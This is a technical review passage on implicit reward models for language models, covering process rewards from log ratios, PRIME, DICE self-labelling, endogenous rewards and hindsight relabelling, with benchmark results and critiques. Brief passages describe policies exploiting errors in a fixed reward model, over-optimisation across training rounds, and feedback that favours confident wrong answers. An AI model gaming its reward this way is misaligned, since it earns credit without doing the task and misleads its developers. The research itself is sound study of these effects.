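The solution's total reward is −0.25, so the model gives it a 44 per cent chance of being right. Since the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.576. The largest drop in reward comes at the second step, which adds the discount instead of subtracting it. The third step is harder to judge, because its arithmetic is correct but it starts from a wrong number. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this by labelling the whole solution up to a given step as right or wrong, instead of the step by itself.

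Yuan and colleagues justify reading the partial sums as values with an identity:

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

The average is over the reference model's possible completions of the solution. Tokens not yet written drop out because averaging the next-token ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the reference model's choices gives the sum of the trained model's probabilities, which is 1.

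This exponential average lies between the mean and the maximum of the possible final rewards. If half of the continuations have a reward of 0.1 and half −0.1, the mean is 0, but with $\beta$ at 0.05 the partial sum is 0.066. Yuan and colleagues argue that lying between the mean and the maximum makes their values more accurate than Math-Shepherd's, which are either one or the other. I don't think that follows, because the identity holds for any two language models, even a pair with no training on mathematics. It means that $q_t$ correctly summarises the model's own final scores. If those scores don't reflect which solutions are right, the step values will be wrong as well.

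### Choosing among solutions

Yuan and colleagues collected eight solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 33,000 mathematical problems and trained the same model on them. The trained model then chose one of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems. It rated each solution by its lowest step reward, so the solution above would get −0.30. Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B each generated candidate solutions. The table gives the average accuracy over the nine combinations of generating model and number of solutions. NCA is another loss for preference pairs, and AutoPSV labels steps with a verifier trained on final answers.

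| How the solution was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample, no choice | 39.1% |
| Implicit rewards, KTO loss | 45.7% |
| AutoPSV | 45.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's log-probabilities, no reward training | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained on the same data | 47.8% |
| Implicit rewards, cross-entropy loss | 48.4% |
| Best published process reward models tested | 49.1% |
| Implicit rewards, NCA loss | 49.4% |
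| Implicit rewards, DPO loss | 50.4% |

The cross-entropy version slightly outperformed Math-Shepherd, which took about 39 times as much computation for data collection and training. The cross-entropy version could also learn from a single solution per problem, whereas the DPO version needs a right and a wrong one. Its accuracy didn't always improve with more candidates, and fell from 70.6 per cent with 4 to 67.2 per cent with 64 when it chose among solutions by the 70-billion-parameter model.

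Yuan and colleagues trained the DPO version further on Math-Shepherd's step labels, and the average fell from 50.4 to 50.1 per cent. They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, since these labels were noisy and their training method may not have been the best.

I think choosing among finished solutions is a weak test of step scores. Choosing by Llama's plain log-probabilities, without any reward training, gave more than half of the DPO version's improvement over a single sample. A model only has to rank complete solutions, so it can choose well for reasons unrelated to individual steps. As in the route-finding experiment of Razin and colleagues, ranking did not require being able to write good answers. The DPO version was the best at choosing solutions but solved only 25.8 per cent of the problems itself, down from 45.2 per cent before this training.

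A more recent comparison, in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026), found little difference between the methods. It used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to generate eight solutions to each problem in three test sets, and ten process reward models to choose among them. Average accuracy was between 60.0 and 60.8 per cent for all ten, although at least one of the eight solutions was correct for 69.1 per cent of the problems. The implicit models scored 60.1 per cent with the cross-entropy loss and 60.0 with DPO.

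Gadetsky and colleagues' own model, uPRM, also scored 60.1 per cent, and they trained it without step labels or correct final answers. They gave a language model a batch of solutions with a plus or minus sign after each step, and used the probabilities it assigned to those signs to measure how plausible a set of error positions was. They trained uPRM to find the most plausible positions. Its signal comes from the probability of a verdict, as with a judge, rather than from a log ratio of the solution's own tokens.

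### Finding the first mistake

ProcessBench tests step scores directly. It contains solutions to mathematical problems, and annotators have marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there is one. A model must find that step or recognise that the whole solution is right. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on faulty solutions and on correct ones, so a model that approves everything scores zero.

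*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports an average F1 of only 23.8 for the implicit process reward model when steps are judged by partial sums, as in earlier work. Using only the current step's reward raised this to 25.4. This may be because a high reward for an early step can keep the partial sum positive after a faulty one. In the shirt problem, if the first step had scored 0.40 instead of 0.10, the partial sums would be 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05. A cut-off at zero would then approve the faulty solution, even though the second step's own reward would still be −0.30.

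Scores from other models give a rough idea of how low these are, though the set-ups differ. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a model trained on step labels estimated from sampled continuations averaged 27.7, so such labels don't guarantee a good result either. uPRM averaged about 48, and the 14-billion-parameter model it was built from averaged about 37 when it judged each solution separately.

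Step labels seem to matter more here than they did for choosing solutions. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had a lot of step-level supervision, performed best overall, while a model trained on pseudo-labels did very badly. Gadetsky and colleagues also accept that uPRM may be worse than the best supervised models at locating errors.

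Training on final answers may also give credit to the wrong tokens. If correct solutions in the training data contain "Therefore" more often than incorrect ones, the model can lower its loss by making that word more probable. Razin and colleagues' analysis of shared tokens implies that a higher score for "Therefore" in one solution will tend to carry over to similar passages in others, even where the argument is unsound. Their experiments measured the ranking of whole answers, so this remains a prediction for step scores.

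Developers can get step scores without step labels from an explicit reward model as well as from log ratios. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) scores each step by taking the reward model's score at the end of that step and subtracting its score at the end of the previous one.

### PRIME: updating the reward model during training

A policy trained against a fixed reward model learns to exploit the model's mistakes. Keeping a process reward model up to date normally requires new step labels for the policy's latest answers. An implicit process reward model can be updated with only a check of each final answer, which reinforcement learning on mathematics or code already includes. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, a training method that updates its reward model this way.

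PRIME starts with three copies of one fine-tuned model, which become the policy, the reward model and the fixed reference. Each round then proceeds as follows:

1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 prompts.
2. A program compares mathematical answers with the known result, or runs code and returns the share of tests passed.
3. A filter removes prompts that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
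4. The reward model and reference score every token, and the cross-entropy loss updates the reward model on the same responses.
5. The token rewards and the outcome reward together give each token an advantage, which PPO's loss uses to update the policy.

For token $t$ of response $i$, with $K$ responses to the prompt, the advantage is

$$A_t^i = \sum_{s \ge t} \gamma^{s-t}\Big[r_\phi(y_s^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \bar r_j\Big] + r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_o(y^j)$$

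where $r_\phi$ is the token reward, $\bar r_j$ is the average token reward in response $j$, $r_o$ is the outcome reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards.

Suppose the shirt solution is one of four responses, two of the others are right, and their average token reward is 0.02. If we treat each step as one token and set $\gamma$ to 1, the three advantages are −0.98, −1.06 and −0.74. The faulty second step gets the largest penalty, but the correct first step gets nearly as much because its advantage includes the rewards that come after it.

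Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions, after which it averaged 28.8 per cent on seven benchmarks of mathematics and programming. Then 240 steps of reinforcement learning raised the average to 36.9 per cent with outcome rewards alone and to 41.0 per cent with PRIME. That 4-point lead is somewhat uncertain, since PRIME's average had been 36.8 per cent at step 80 and 36.5 at step 160. But PRIME also led by 3.7 per cent in a run of 800 steps and by about 4.4 per cent in one with 16 responses per prompt.

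PRIME reached the same training reward as the outcome-only method in 40 per cent of the steps. Each step took 28 per cent longer (680 seconds against 531), so training was about twice as fast overall. After 592 steps, the average score had risen to 43.9 per cent, and the model beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on six of the seven benchmarks with a tenth as much training data. According to the abstract, it won on all seven, but on MATH-500 it scored 79.2 per cent against Qwen's 79.8.

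The ablations support updating the reward model. Cui and colleagues tried starting with one they had already trained on 500,000 extra responses from other models. When they kept it fixed, it ranked right and wrong responses well at first but became steadily less accurate as the policy changed. Updating it during training helped, but starting with a plain copy of the fine-tuned model worked better still, even though the copy initially gives every token a reward of zero. They suspect the copy suits the policy better because it learns only from the policy's own responses. Adding PRIME's rewards also improved training with REINFORCE (a basic policy-gradient method), GRPO and PPO.

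It is less clear that the gains come from better credit for individual tokens. Cui and colleagues compared two ways of using the implicit rewards. The first takes the outcome reward and subtracts the implicit rewards of all tokens before the current one, as PPO subtracts its value estimate. The second, PRIME's default, adds up the implicit rewards from the current token to the end, and it gave much higher training rewards. With no discount, that sum equals the response's total implicit reward minus the same earlier rewards, so the two versions differ only by an amount that is the same for every token in the response. The default's higher training rewards must therefore come from how it weights whole responses.

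Adding up step rewards has another drawback. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes PURE, a method whose developers argue that adding up imperfect rewards also adds up their errors, which lets the policy gain reward from steps scored too high. PURE instead assigns the lowest step reward to every step up to and including the worst one, and 0 to later steps. In the shirt problem, the first two steps would each get −0.30 and the third would get 0, so the correct first step would be penalised as much as the mistake.

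*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the approach to agents, treating each action as a step. Its method trains on pairs of attempts at the same task and uses the previous policy as the reference. The paper describes PRIME as limited to tasks with a binary outcome, although Cui and colleagues also used the fraction of tests passed.

Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE to compare uPRM with a process reward model trained on human step labels, keeping both reward models fixed during training. With the supervised model as the only reward, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 rounds. With uPRM, training ran to the end, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored about 4 points higher than the same model trained on outcome rewards. They did not test PRIME, so we don't know whether an implicit model that learns during training would do better than a fixed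 one that needs no answers.

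## Using a model's implicit reward to label new training data

PRIME updates its reward model by checking every final answer. Open-ended tasks such as giving advice have no such check, and preferences are expensive to collect. A model that has finished DPO training can still score its own new answers with the log ratio, and developers can turn those scores into new preference pairs.

### The training loop

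Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, call their version of this loop DICE. They started from two models that had already been through DPO on UltraFeedback, Zephyr-7B-beta and a version of Llama-3-8B. Each round has five steps:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. The implicit reward scores them. In the first round it compares the DPO model with its original reference, and in later rounds it compares the current policy with the previous one.
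3. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one in a new pair, and the lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected one.
4. The researchers mix the new pairs with some of the original UltraFeedback pairs.
5. The policy trains on 9,600 pairs with the DPO loss, using a frozen copy of itself from the start of the round as the new reference.

The raw scores strongly favoured long answers. In the first round, the preferred answers averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for each character and searched for the value that made the two groups about equally long. With a penalty of 0.023, the preferred answers averaged 21 characters shorter than the rejected ones.

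The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where Zephyr started at 12.7 per cent and Llama at 18.2.

| Further training | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 2 | Llama, round 1 | Llama, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 13.4% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| The same, with a new reference each round | 13.4% | 4.6% | 22.3% | 22.5% |
| New answers, with the model prompted as judge | 15.4% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
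| New answers, with implicit rewards (DICE) | 19.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

Chen and colleagues used the AlpacaEval 2 results to choose some of their settings, which could have inflated these figures. They tested the same settings on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions with a different judge model, and the gains were at least as large. Zephyr rose from 10.2 to 18.5 per cent and Llama from 22.3 to 39.1 per cent.

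### Where a gain could come from

Nobody supplies a new judgement in steps 1 to 3, so it is odd that the loop helps at all. The formula for the best policy gives part of the answer. Let $\pi_0$ be the original reference and $\pi_1$ the DPO model, so the implicit reward is $\beta \log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$. If the next round used $\pi_0$ as its reference again, the best policy for this reward would be $\pi_1$, and nothing would change. DICE uses $\pi_1$ as the reference, which gives

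$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_1 \exp\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\right) = \frac{\pi_1^2}{\pi_0}$$

The second round moves the policy as far again in the same direction as the first. In the earlier example with a bland and a helpful answer, DPO raised the helpful answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.69, and an ideal second round would raise it to 0.98. Halving $\beta$ in the original training would have produced the same policy. If the first round had favoured a false answer by the same amount, that answer would also end up at 0.98.

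This calculation assumes that training reaches its optimum and that the labels are as noisy as the Bradley-Terry model implies. DICE always labels the higher score as the winner and trains for only 300 steps, so its policies won't follow the formula exactly. The formula does show that another round can improve the policy without new information if the first round stopped too soon or used too large a $\beta$.

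The baselines let us check how much of the gain came from unfinished training. If the original DPO run had ended too early, more training on the original pairs should have helped about as much as DICE. This extra training raised Llama's score by up to 4.3 points, just under half of DICE's 9.4. It raised Zephyr's score by 0.7 points in the first round, then lowered it sharply in the second.

New answers help because they can include bad answers that the policy now writes but the stored pairs don't cover. The baseline in which the model judges its own new answers also has this advantage, and in its better round it gained 2.7 points for Zephyr and 3.6 for Llama.

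DICE can do better than that baseline only if its labels are better, which is possible if the implicit reward can rank answers that the policy cannot yet reliably produce. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8 per cent of the time, compared with 62.4 per cent for an explicit reward model trained on the same preference data. The test favours the implicit reward, so this result does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that explicit models usually rank unfamiliar answers better. Chen and colleagues drew the pairs from the first round's training set, where each pair consists of the two answers whose implicit rewards were furthest apart after the length penalty. The explicit model may have given the two answers in many of those pairs nearly equal scores.

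The implicit reward might also average out mistakes in individual labels, since it is learned from tens of thousands of them. For Zephyr, training on self-labelled pairs alone beat training on the original pairs alone, by 18.9 to 13.4 per cent. But the two sets contain different answers as well as different labels, so the gain could come from fresher answers rather than cleaner labels. Relabelling the original answers would be a better test.

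### Length bias and repeated errors

The length penalty mattered more than these explanations would suggest. When Chen and colleagues removed both the penalty and the original pairs, one round raised Zephyr's length-adjusted win rate only from 12.7 to 13.3 per cent, and its answers averaged 2,570 characters. Restoring the penalty brought the win rate to 18.9 per cent and the average length to 2,109 characters. Doubling the penalty cut the average length to 876 characters, but the win rate fell to 14.4 per cent.

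The penalty also raised the unadjusted win rate, from 15.4 to 19.3 per cent, so its benefit was not limited to the metric that corrects for length. But the researchers added the rule that preferred and rejected answers should be equally long because they knew about the bias, and did not derive it from the model's own scores. Most of the first-round gain in the adjusted win rate therefore depends on outside information, although it is very easy to supply.

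Chen and colleagues also call mixing in the original pairs critical, because a model trained only on its own labels might keep reinforcing its mistakes. Their results support this only weakly. In the first round, Zephyr scored 19.0 per cent with half original pairs and 18.9 with none. Llama did best with a tenth original pairs, scoring 27.6 per cent compared with 26.9 with none, and on Arena-Hard these two mixtures tied at 39.1.

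A third round lowered Zephyr's score from 20.7 to 14.0 per cent and Llama's from 27.6 to 20.6, though both stayed above their starting points. This is consistent with over-optimisation, since each round, if optimised perfectly, pushes the policy further towards the same imperfect reward. After three such rounds, the policy would match one trained with a quarter of the original $\beta$. Llama also got worse in the third round when it acted as its own judge, so the problem isn't specific to implicit rewards. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts contributed.

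These results are from 2024 and come from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The gains may depend on the training method. When the researchers used Zephyr's implicit reward with PPO instead of DPO, the length-adjusted win rate rose by only 0.6 points and the unadjusted win rate fell.

### A reward from imitation alone

DICE needs preference data for its first round, but some researchers argue that a model trained only to imitate text also contains a reward. They apply inverse reinforcement learning to the training data, treating its text as the behaviour to explain.

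Let $Q(s,a)$ be the network's raw score, or logit, for the next token $a$ after a text $s$. The softmax then gives

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')$$

The best policy in token-level reinforcement learning has the same form, with $Q$ as the expected total reward from choosing $a$, including a bonus for randomness. If we read the logits in this way, we can solve for the immediate reward. With $s'$ as the text after adding $a$, it is

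$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s') = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$$

Next-token training doesn't determine this reward for a single token. Adding 5 to every logit at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the reward of the token at that position by 5 and lowers the previous token's by 5.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the training loss that connects the values at neighbouring positions:

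$$\lambda\big(\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2 - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The first term penalises the square of the implied reward on human-written text, with a discount $\gamma$ on later values. The second is ordinary next-token training. Setting $\lambda$ to zero leaves ordinary imitation, so the two methods differ only in the penalty.

The researchers then measured how well the implied rewards matched the quality of text the models wrote. For ordinary imitation, the rank correlation between the rewards and standard measures of summaries, translations and mathematical answers was between −0.05 and 0.04. With the extra term and some of the model's own samples in the training data, it was between 0.17 and 0.65. The samples let training contrast human text with the model's attempts, which plain imitation doesn't do.

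Wulfmeier and colleagues calculated these correlations over whole validation sets, so they compared answers to different prompts. An imitation reward could have a low correlation on this test and still correctly rank several answers to the same prompt.

### The claim that every language model contains a reward model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a powerful general reward model, which they call the endogenous reward. They use the token reward above and add it up over an answer. Each $V(s')$ cancels against the $V(s)$ of the next token, which leaves

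$$r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

Because $V(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, this reward ranks answers by their plain log-probability. The usual objections to that score still apply, such as its bias toward short answers.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the proof assumes the training data are near-optimal demonstrations. For a general model, that would mean treating the web as the work of an expert, and a common misconception would receive a higher reward than a rarely stated fact. *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the proof and concludes that the reward captures the "logical consistency of the data", but no step in the proof refers to logic, and the proof would work equally well for a model trained on illogical text.

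Li and colleagues also prove that the preferences implied by their reward differ from the true ones by at most $H\varepsilon/2$ when their temperature parameter is 1. Here $H$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any token's log-probability. For an answer of 200 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound is 1, which is the largest difference possible, so we learn little from the guarantee for answers of ordinary length.

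The experiments also test a slightly different score, in which later tokens have less weight. On RM-Bench, a set of preference pairs, every token from the 50th on counted for 3 per cent as much as the first. With unequal weights the values no longer cancel, so two models with identical probabilities can give different scores. The weights also limit how much length lowers a long answer's score.

On RM-Bench, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 70.2 per cent accuracy. The best of three ways of prompting the same model to judge responses averaged 64.6 per cent, and the best trained reward model averaged 70.1. The 5.6-point lead over prompting is useful evidence, but the 0.1-point lead over the trained model is negligible and came largely from chat, where the endogenous reward scored 84.7 per cent. It was behind all three explicit reward models in mathematics (56.7) and code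 (53.2). The result doesn't show what imitation alone can do, because finished chat models like Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct have usually had preference training.

The score changes with the instructions in the system prompt. Li and colleagues tested it on preferences from four fields, with a system prompt for each, and in every field the matching prompt gave the highest accuracy. On academic preferences, the academic prompt reached 76.9 per cent and the entertainment prompt 30.4 per cent.

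### Training a model on its own probabilities

The circularity is easiest to see when a model trains on its own endogenous reward. The derivation assumes a bonus for randomness. If training keeps that bonus at the same strength, the best policy is the model that supplied the reward. Li and colleagues leave the bonus out of their theorem about the trained policy. Without it, the best policy for the unweighted reward always writes the most probable answer.

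Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40 per cent of the time and each of six wrong answers 10 per cent of the time. Always choosing the most probable answer raises its accuracy on this problem from 40 to 100 per cent. If it instead gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, its accuracy falls from 30 per cent to zero. Training of this kind can improve a model that gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one, without teaching it anything new. It also makes the model more confident in its most common errors.

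Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own reward and raised its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8 per cent. This is a cleaner test than RM-Bench because the model had not been instruction-tuned. But they compared the result only with the original model, sampled at the same temperature, 0.6. Sampling the original at a lower temperature would also favour its most probable answers, and might recover some of the gain without training. About 92 per cent of the reward's weight was on the first 50 tokens, so a long solution's final answer had almost no direct effect on its score. The published example suggests that training mostly stopped the model from rambling. Before training, the model wrote several Python programs without ever giving an answer, and afterwards it gave a short, correct solution.

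Li and colleagues also prove an error bound for the trained policy that grows with $H$, while the bound for the original model grows with $H^2$. Both are upper limits, so the smaller one doesn't prove that training improves the model. They acknowledge that a second round with a newly extracted reward would add nothing, and that the method could amplify false or harmful patterns from the training data.

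Pretraining can pass on values as well as factual errors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma differ in how they score words about agency (such as achievement) and communion (such as caring for others). The log-probabilities of the underlying pretrained models differ in the same way. A reward taken directly from those log-probabilities would have no preference data to correct it.

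In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) avoid the preference for short answers by subtracting the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning on demonstrations. Each token's score is then the change in its log-probability over the second half of training. When they replaced the correct multiplier of 1.2 with 2.2 in a problem about overtime pay, the first "2" received a low score. They report that reinforcement learning with these scores, using the same prompts and no new demonstrations, produced a model that beat the fine-tuned one on four instruction-following benchmarks. As with DICE, training reinforces changes the policy has already made, so a mistake learned in the second half of fine-tuning would also become more likely.

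### Selecting pairs, changing language and guiding decoding

Implicit rewards can also help without replacing the original labels. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards to decide which existing pairs to train on. A small gap marks a pair that is hard for the model to rank, though it can also mean that the answers are equally good. The annotator's label still provides the correct order, so the model isn't trained on its own rankings.

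*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) takes a model trained on English preferences and has it answer prompts in other languages. To score an answer in Spanish, for example, the method computes the answer's log ratio given the English version of the instruction. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair for the next round of training. The method depends on how well this score, learned from English preferences, carries over to text in other languages.

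In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), the log ratio guides the writing of the answer itself. Each candidate token gets the score

$$(1-\alpha)\log\frac{\pi_r(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)} + \alpha \log \pi_r(y_t)$$

where $\pi_r$ is the model after preference training. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 under both models, while another has 0.3 after training and 0.1 before. Ordinary decoding, with $\alpha$ at 1, favours the first token. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the scores are −0.35 and −0.05, so the second token wins.

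Very rare tokens can distort this kind of score. A token whose probability rises from one in 100 million to one in a million has a log ratio of 4.6, while one that rises from 0.2 to 0.4 has a log ratio of only 0.69. To address this problem when ranking single tokens, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* multiplies the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. The common token then scores 0.21 and the rare one about 0.000002.

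## Hindsight relabelling: learning to answer under stated feedback

DPO, PRIME and DICE all turn feedback into a label or a score before training. Feedback can also go into the language model's prompt, and the first fine-tuning methods to do this borrowed hindsight relabelling from robotics.

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one policy for many goals by giving it the goal as an input. Suppose a robot has to push a block to the left but pushes it to the right. The attempt earns no reward, but it shows how to push a block to the right. Hindsight experience replay (Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) stores a second copy of the attempt, labelled with the goal the robot actually reached. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies the idea to robots that follow instructions in everyday language, notes that every attempt succeeds at some task.

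In hindsight relabelling for language models, the instruction serves as the goal. If a model answers 41 to "What is 17 × 3?", developers can change the instruction to ask for a wrong answer to that question, which makes 41 a good response. They can then train on the relabelled example as usual, by raising the probability of the response's tokens. At test time, they ask for the kind of answer they want.

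Three hindsight relabelling algorithms use different kinds of feedback. *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) introduces Chain of Hindsight, which uses preference pairs. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), which uses right-or-wrong checks. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the feedback-conditional policy (FCP), which uses written comments.

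| | Chain of Hindsight | HIR | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Two answers and a preference | The model's own answers, each marked right or wrong | The model's own answers, each with a comment |
| Training text | What is 17 × 3? Bad: 41. Good: 51. | Generate a wrong answer to this problem. What is 17 × 3? 41. | Concise but incorrect. What is 17 × 3? 41. |
| Loss | Next-token loss on the answers | Next-token loss on the answer, plus contrastive and entropy terms | Next-token loss on the answer |
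| Prompt at test time | "Good" | "Generate a correct answer to this problem" | A favourable comment, such as "Correct and clear" |

### The two algorithms of 2023

HIR alternates between sampling answers and training on them. The model answers each question under the instruction to generate a correct answer, and a script compares the result with the known answer. If the result is wrong, the script replaces "correct" with "wrong" in the instruction. The researchers also cut answers at random points and trained the model to finish them under the new instruction.

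Next-token training alone might teach the model to give the same answer whatever the instruction. The contrastive term discourages this. For a batch of $n$ examples, let $P_{ik}$ be the log-probability of output $i$ under the question and instruction of example $k$. The term is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\exp(P_{ii})}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(P_{ik})}$$

In a batch of two, an output with a log-probability of −2 under both its own prompt and the other one adds 0.69 to the loss. If its log-probability under the other prompt falls to −5, it adds only 0.05. The entropy term keeps the model's samples varied in later rounds.

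Zhang and colleagues tested HIR on 12 reasoning tasks with FLAN-T5-large, which has fewer than a billion parameters. Training with HIR raised the model's average accuracy from 26.8 to 67.7 per cent. PPO reached 34.7 per cent, and Final-Answer RL, which imitates the correct answers and discards the rest, reached 56.2. Ordinary fine-tuning on the known correct answers reached 64.1. The researchers were dissatisfied with their PPO results, so Final-Answer RL is the more useful comparison. It used the same code and settings as HIR and differed only in discarding the incorrect answers.

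More than half of HIR's lead over Final-Answer RL came from two tasks, which involve tracking five or seven objects as people swap them. On the version with seven objects, HIR scored 42.6 per cent with FLAN-T5-large but 68.3 with the smaller FLAN-T5-base, so results on single tasks are erratic. Removing the entropy term cut accuracy on a task about geometric shapes from 90.3 to 47.2 per cent. No run removed the contrastive term, so it is unclear how much the relabelled text helped by itself.

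Chain of Hindsight puts both answers of a preference pair into one training text. The model predicts the second answer given the first and feedback phrases such as "a bad summary is" and "a better summary is". The loss excludes these phrases because the model doesn't need to generate them. Some templates put the good answer first and others put it second, so at test time the model can start directly from "Good".

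The two answers in a pair are often similar, so the model can predict the second by copying the first. Liu and colleagues therefore hid up to 5 per cent of the earlier tokens at random during training. They also mixed in ordinary pretraining text to preserve the model's general abilities.

The Chain of Hindsight paper trained GPT-J on human comparisons of summaries, conversations and researched answers. Seventy-five paid labellers then compared its outputs with those of other methods. For summaries, the labellers preferred Chain of Hindsight to PPO-based training in 45.3 per cent of comparisons, preferred PPO-based training in 30.8 per cent, and rated the rest as ties. For conversations, the figures were 36.9 and 23.4 per cent. The labellers also preferred Chain of Hindsight to conditional fine-tuning, a simpler method with one answer per training text, by 42.3 to 29.6 per cent on summaries,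 which suggests that training on both answers together helped.

The wording of the feedback mattered much less. When the researchers compared their varied templates with plain "good" and "bad" labels, 74.3 per cent of comparisons were ties, and the varied templates won 15.1 per cent and lost 10.6 per cent. The researchers produced all of this feedback by filling in templates from ratings, so the experiment didn't test comments people wrote about particular answers.

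### How conditioning on feedback becomes a reward

Suppose a reference model writes answer A 80 per cent of the time and answer B 20 per cent of the time. Readers call A "good" one time in ten and B nine times in ten. A sample of 1,000 answers then contains 800 copies of A, with 80 labelled "good", and 200 copies of B, with 180 labelled "good". A model learning to predict the answer that follows "good" is therefore trained on 260 examples, 180 of which are B. If it fits them perfectly, it gives B a probability of 0.69 and A 0.31.

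This is Bayes' rule. Let $p(f \mid x, y)$ be the chance that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ receives feedback $f$. The ideal feedback-conditioned model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x, f) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, p(f \mid x, y)}{p(f \mid x)}, \qquad p(f \mid x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, p(f \mid x, y')$$

Luo and colleagues point out that it also solves the KL-penalised problem from which DPO starts, with $\log p(f \mid x, y)$ as the reward, $\beta$ at 1 and $p(f \mid x)$ in the role of $Z(x)$. The ideal feedback-conditioned model is therefore the policy that maximises

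$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log p(f \mid x, y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Its log ratio to the reference model recovers the reward, apart from a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x, f)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \log p(f \mid x, y) - \log p(f \mid x)$$

In the example, the rewards are $\log 0.1 = -2.30$ for A and $\log 0.9 = -0.11$ for B. The average chance of "good" is 0.26, and its logarithm is −1.35, so the log ratios are −0.96 for A and 1.24 for B. A positive log ratio means the answer receives this feedback more often than the reference model's average answer.

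| | Reference | "Good", share received | Given "good" | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.31 | −0.96 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 1.24 |

The reward here is the log-probability of a comment, so it reflects quality only as far as the people or programs giving the feedback recognise it. If readers praise a confident wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and a hedged correct one 30 per cent of the time, conditioning on praise doubles the odds of the wrong answer relative to the correct one.

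Developers can collect comments from real users, but they cannot compute the probability $p(f \mid x, y)$ of a comment. As in the derivation of DPO, maximising the objective means minimising the KL divergence from the policy to the ideal model, which here requires that probability. Luo and colleagues instead minimise the divergence from the ideal model to the policy, averaged over all the feedback that occurs. This reduces to next-token training on the sampled answers with their comments in the prompt.

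Both directions have the same solution when the network can represent it, but a more limited network may reach a different solution under each. Next-token training penalises the network heavily for giving almost no probability to any answer that received the comment, whereas the other direction lets it put most of its probability on a few of those answers.

If a pass-or-fail check is accurate and the feedback $f$ is "correct", $p(f \mid x, y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The ideal model is then the reference model with wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. Imitating only the correct answers, as Final-Answer RL does, leads to the same distribution. With unlimited data and a network that can fit any distribution, also training on the wrong answers would therefore not change the model's behaviour under "correct".

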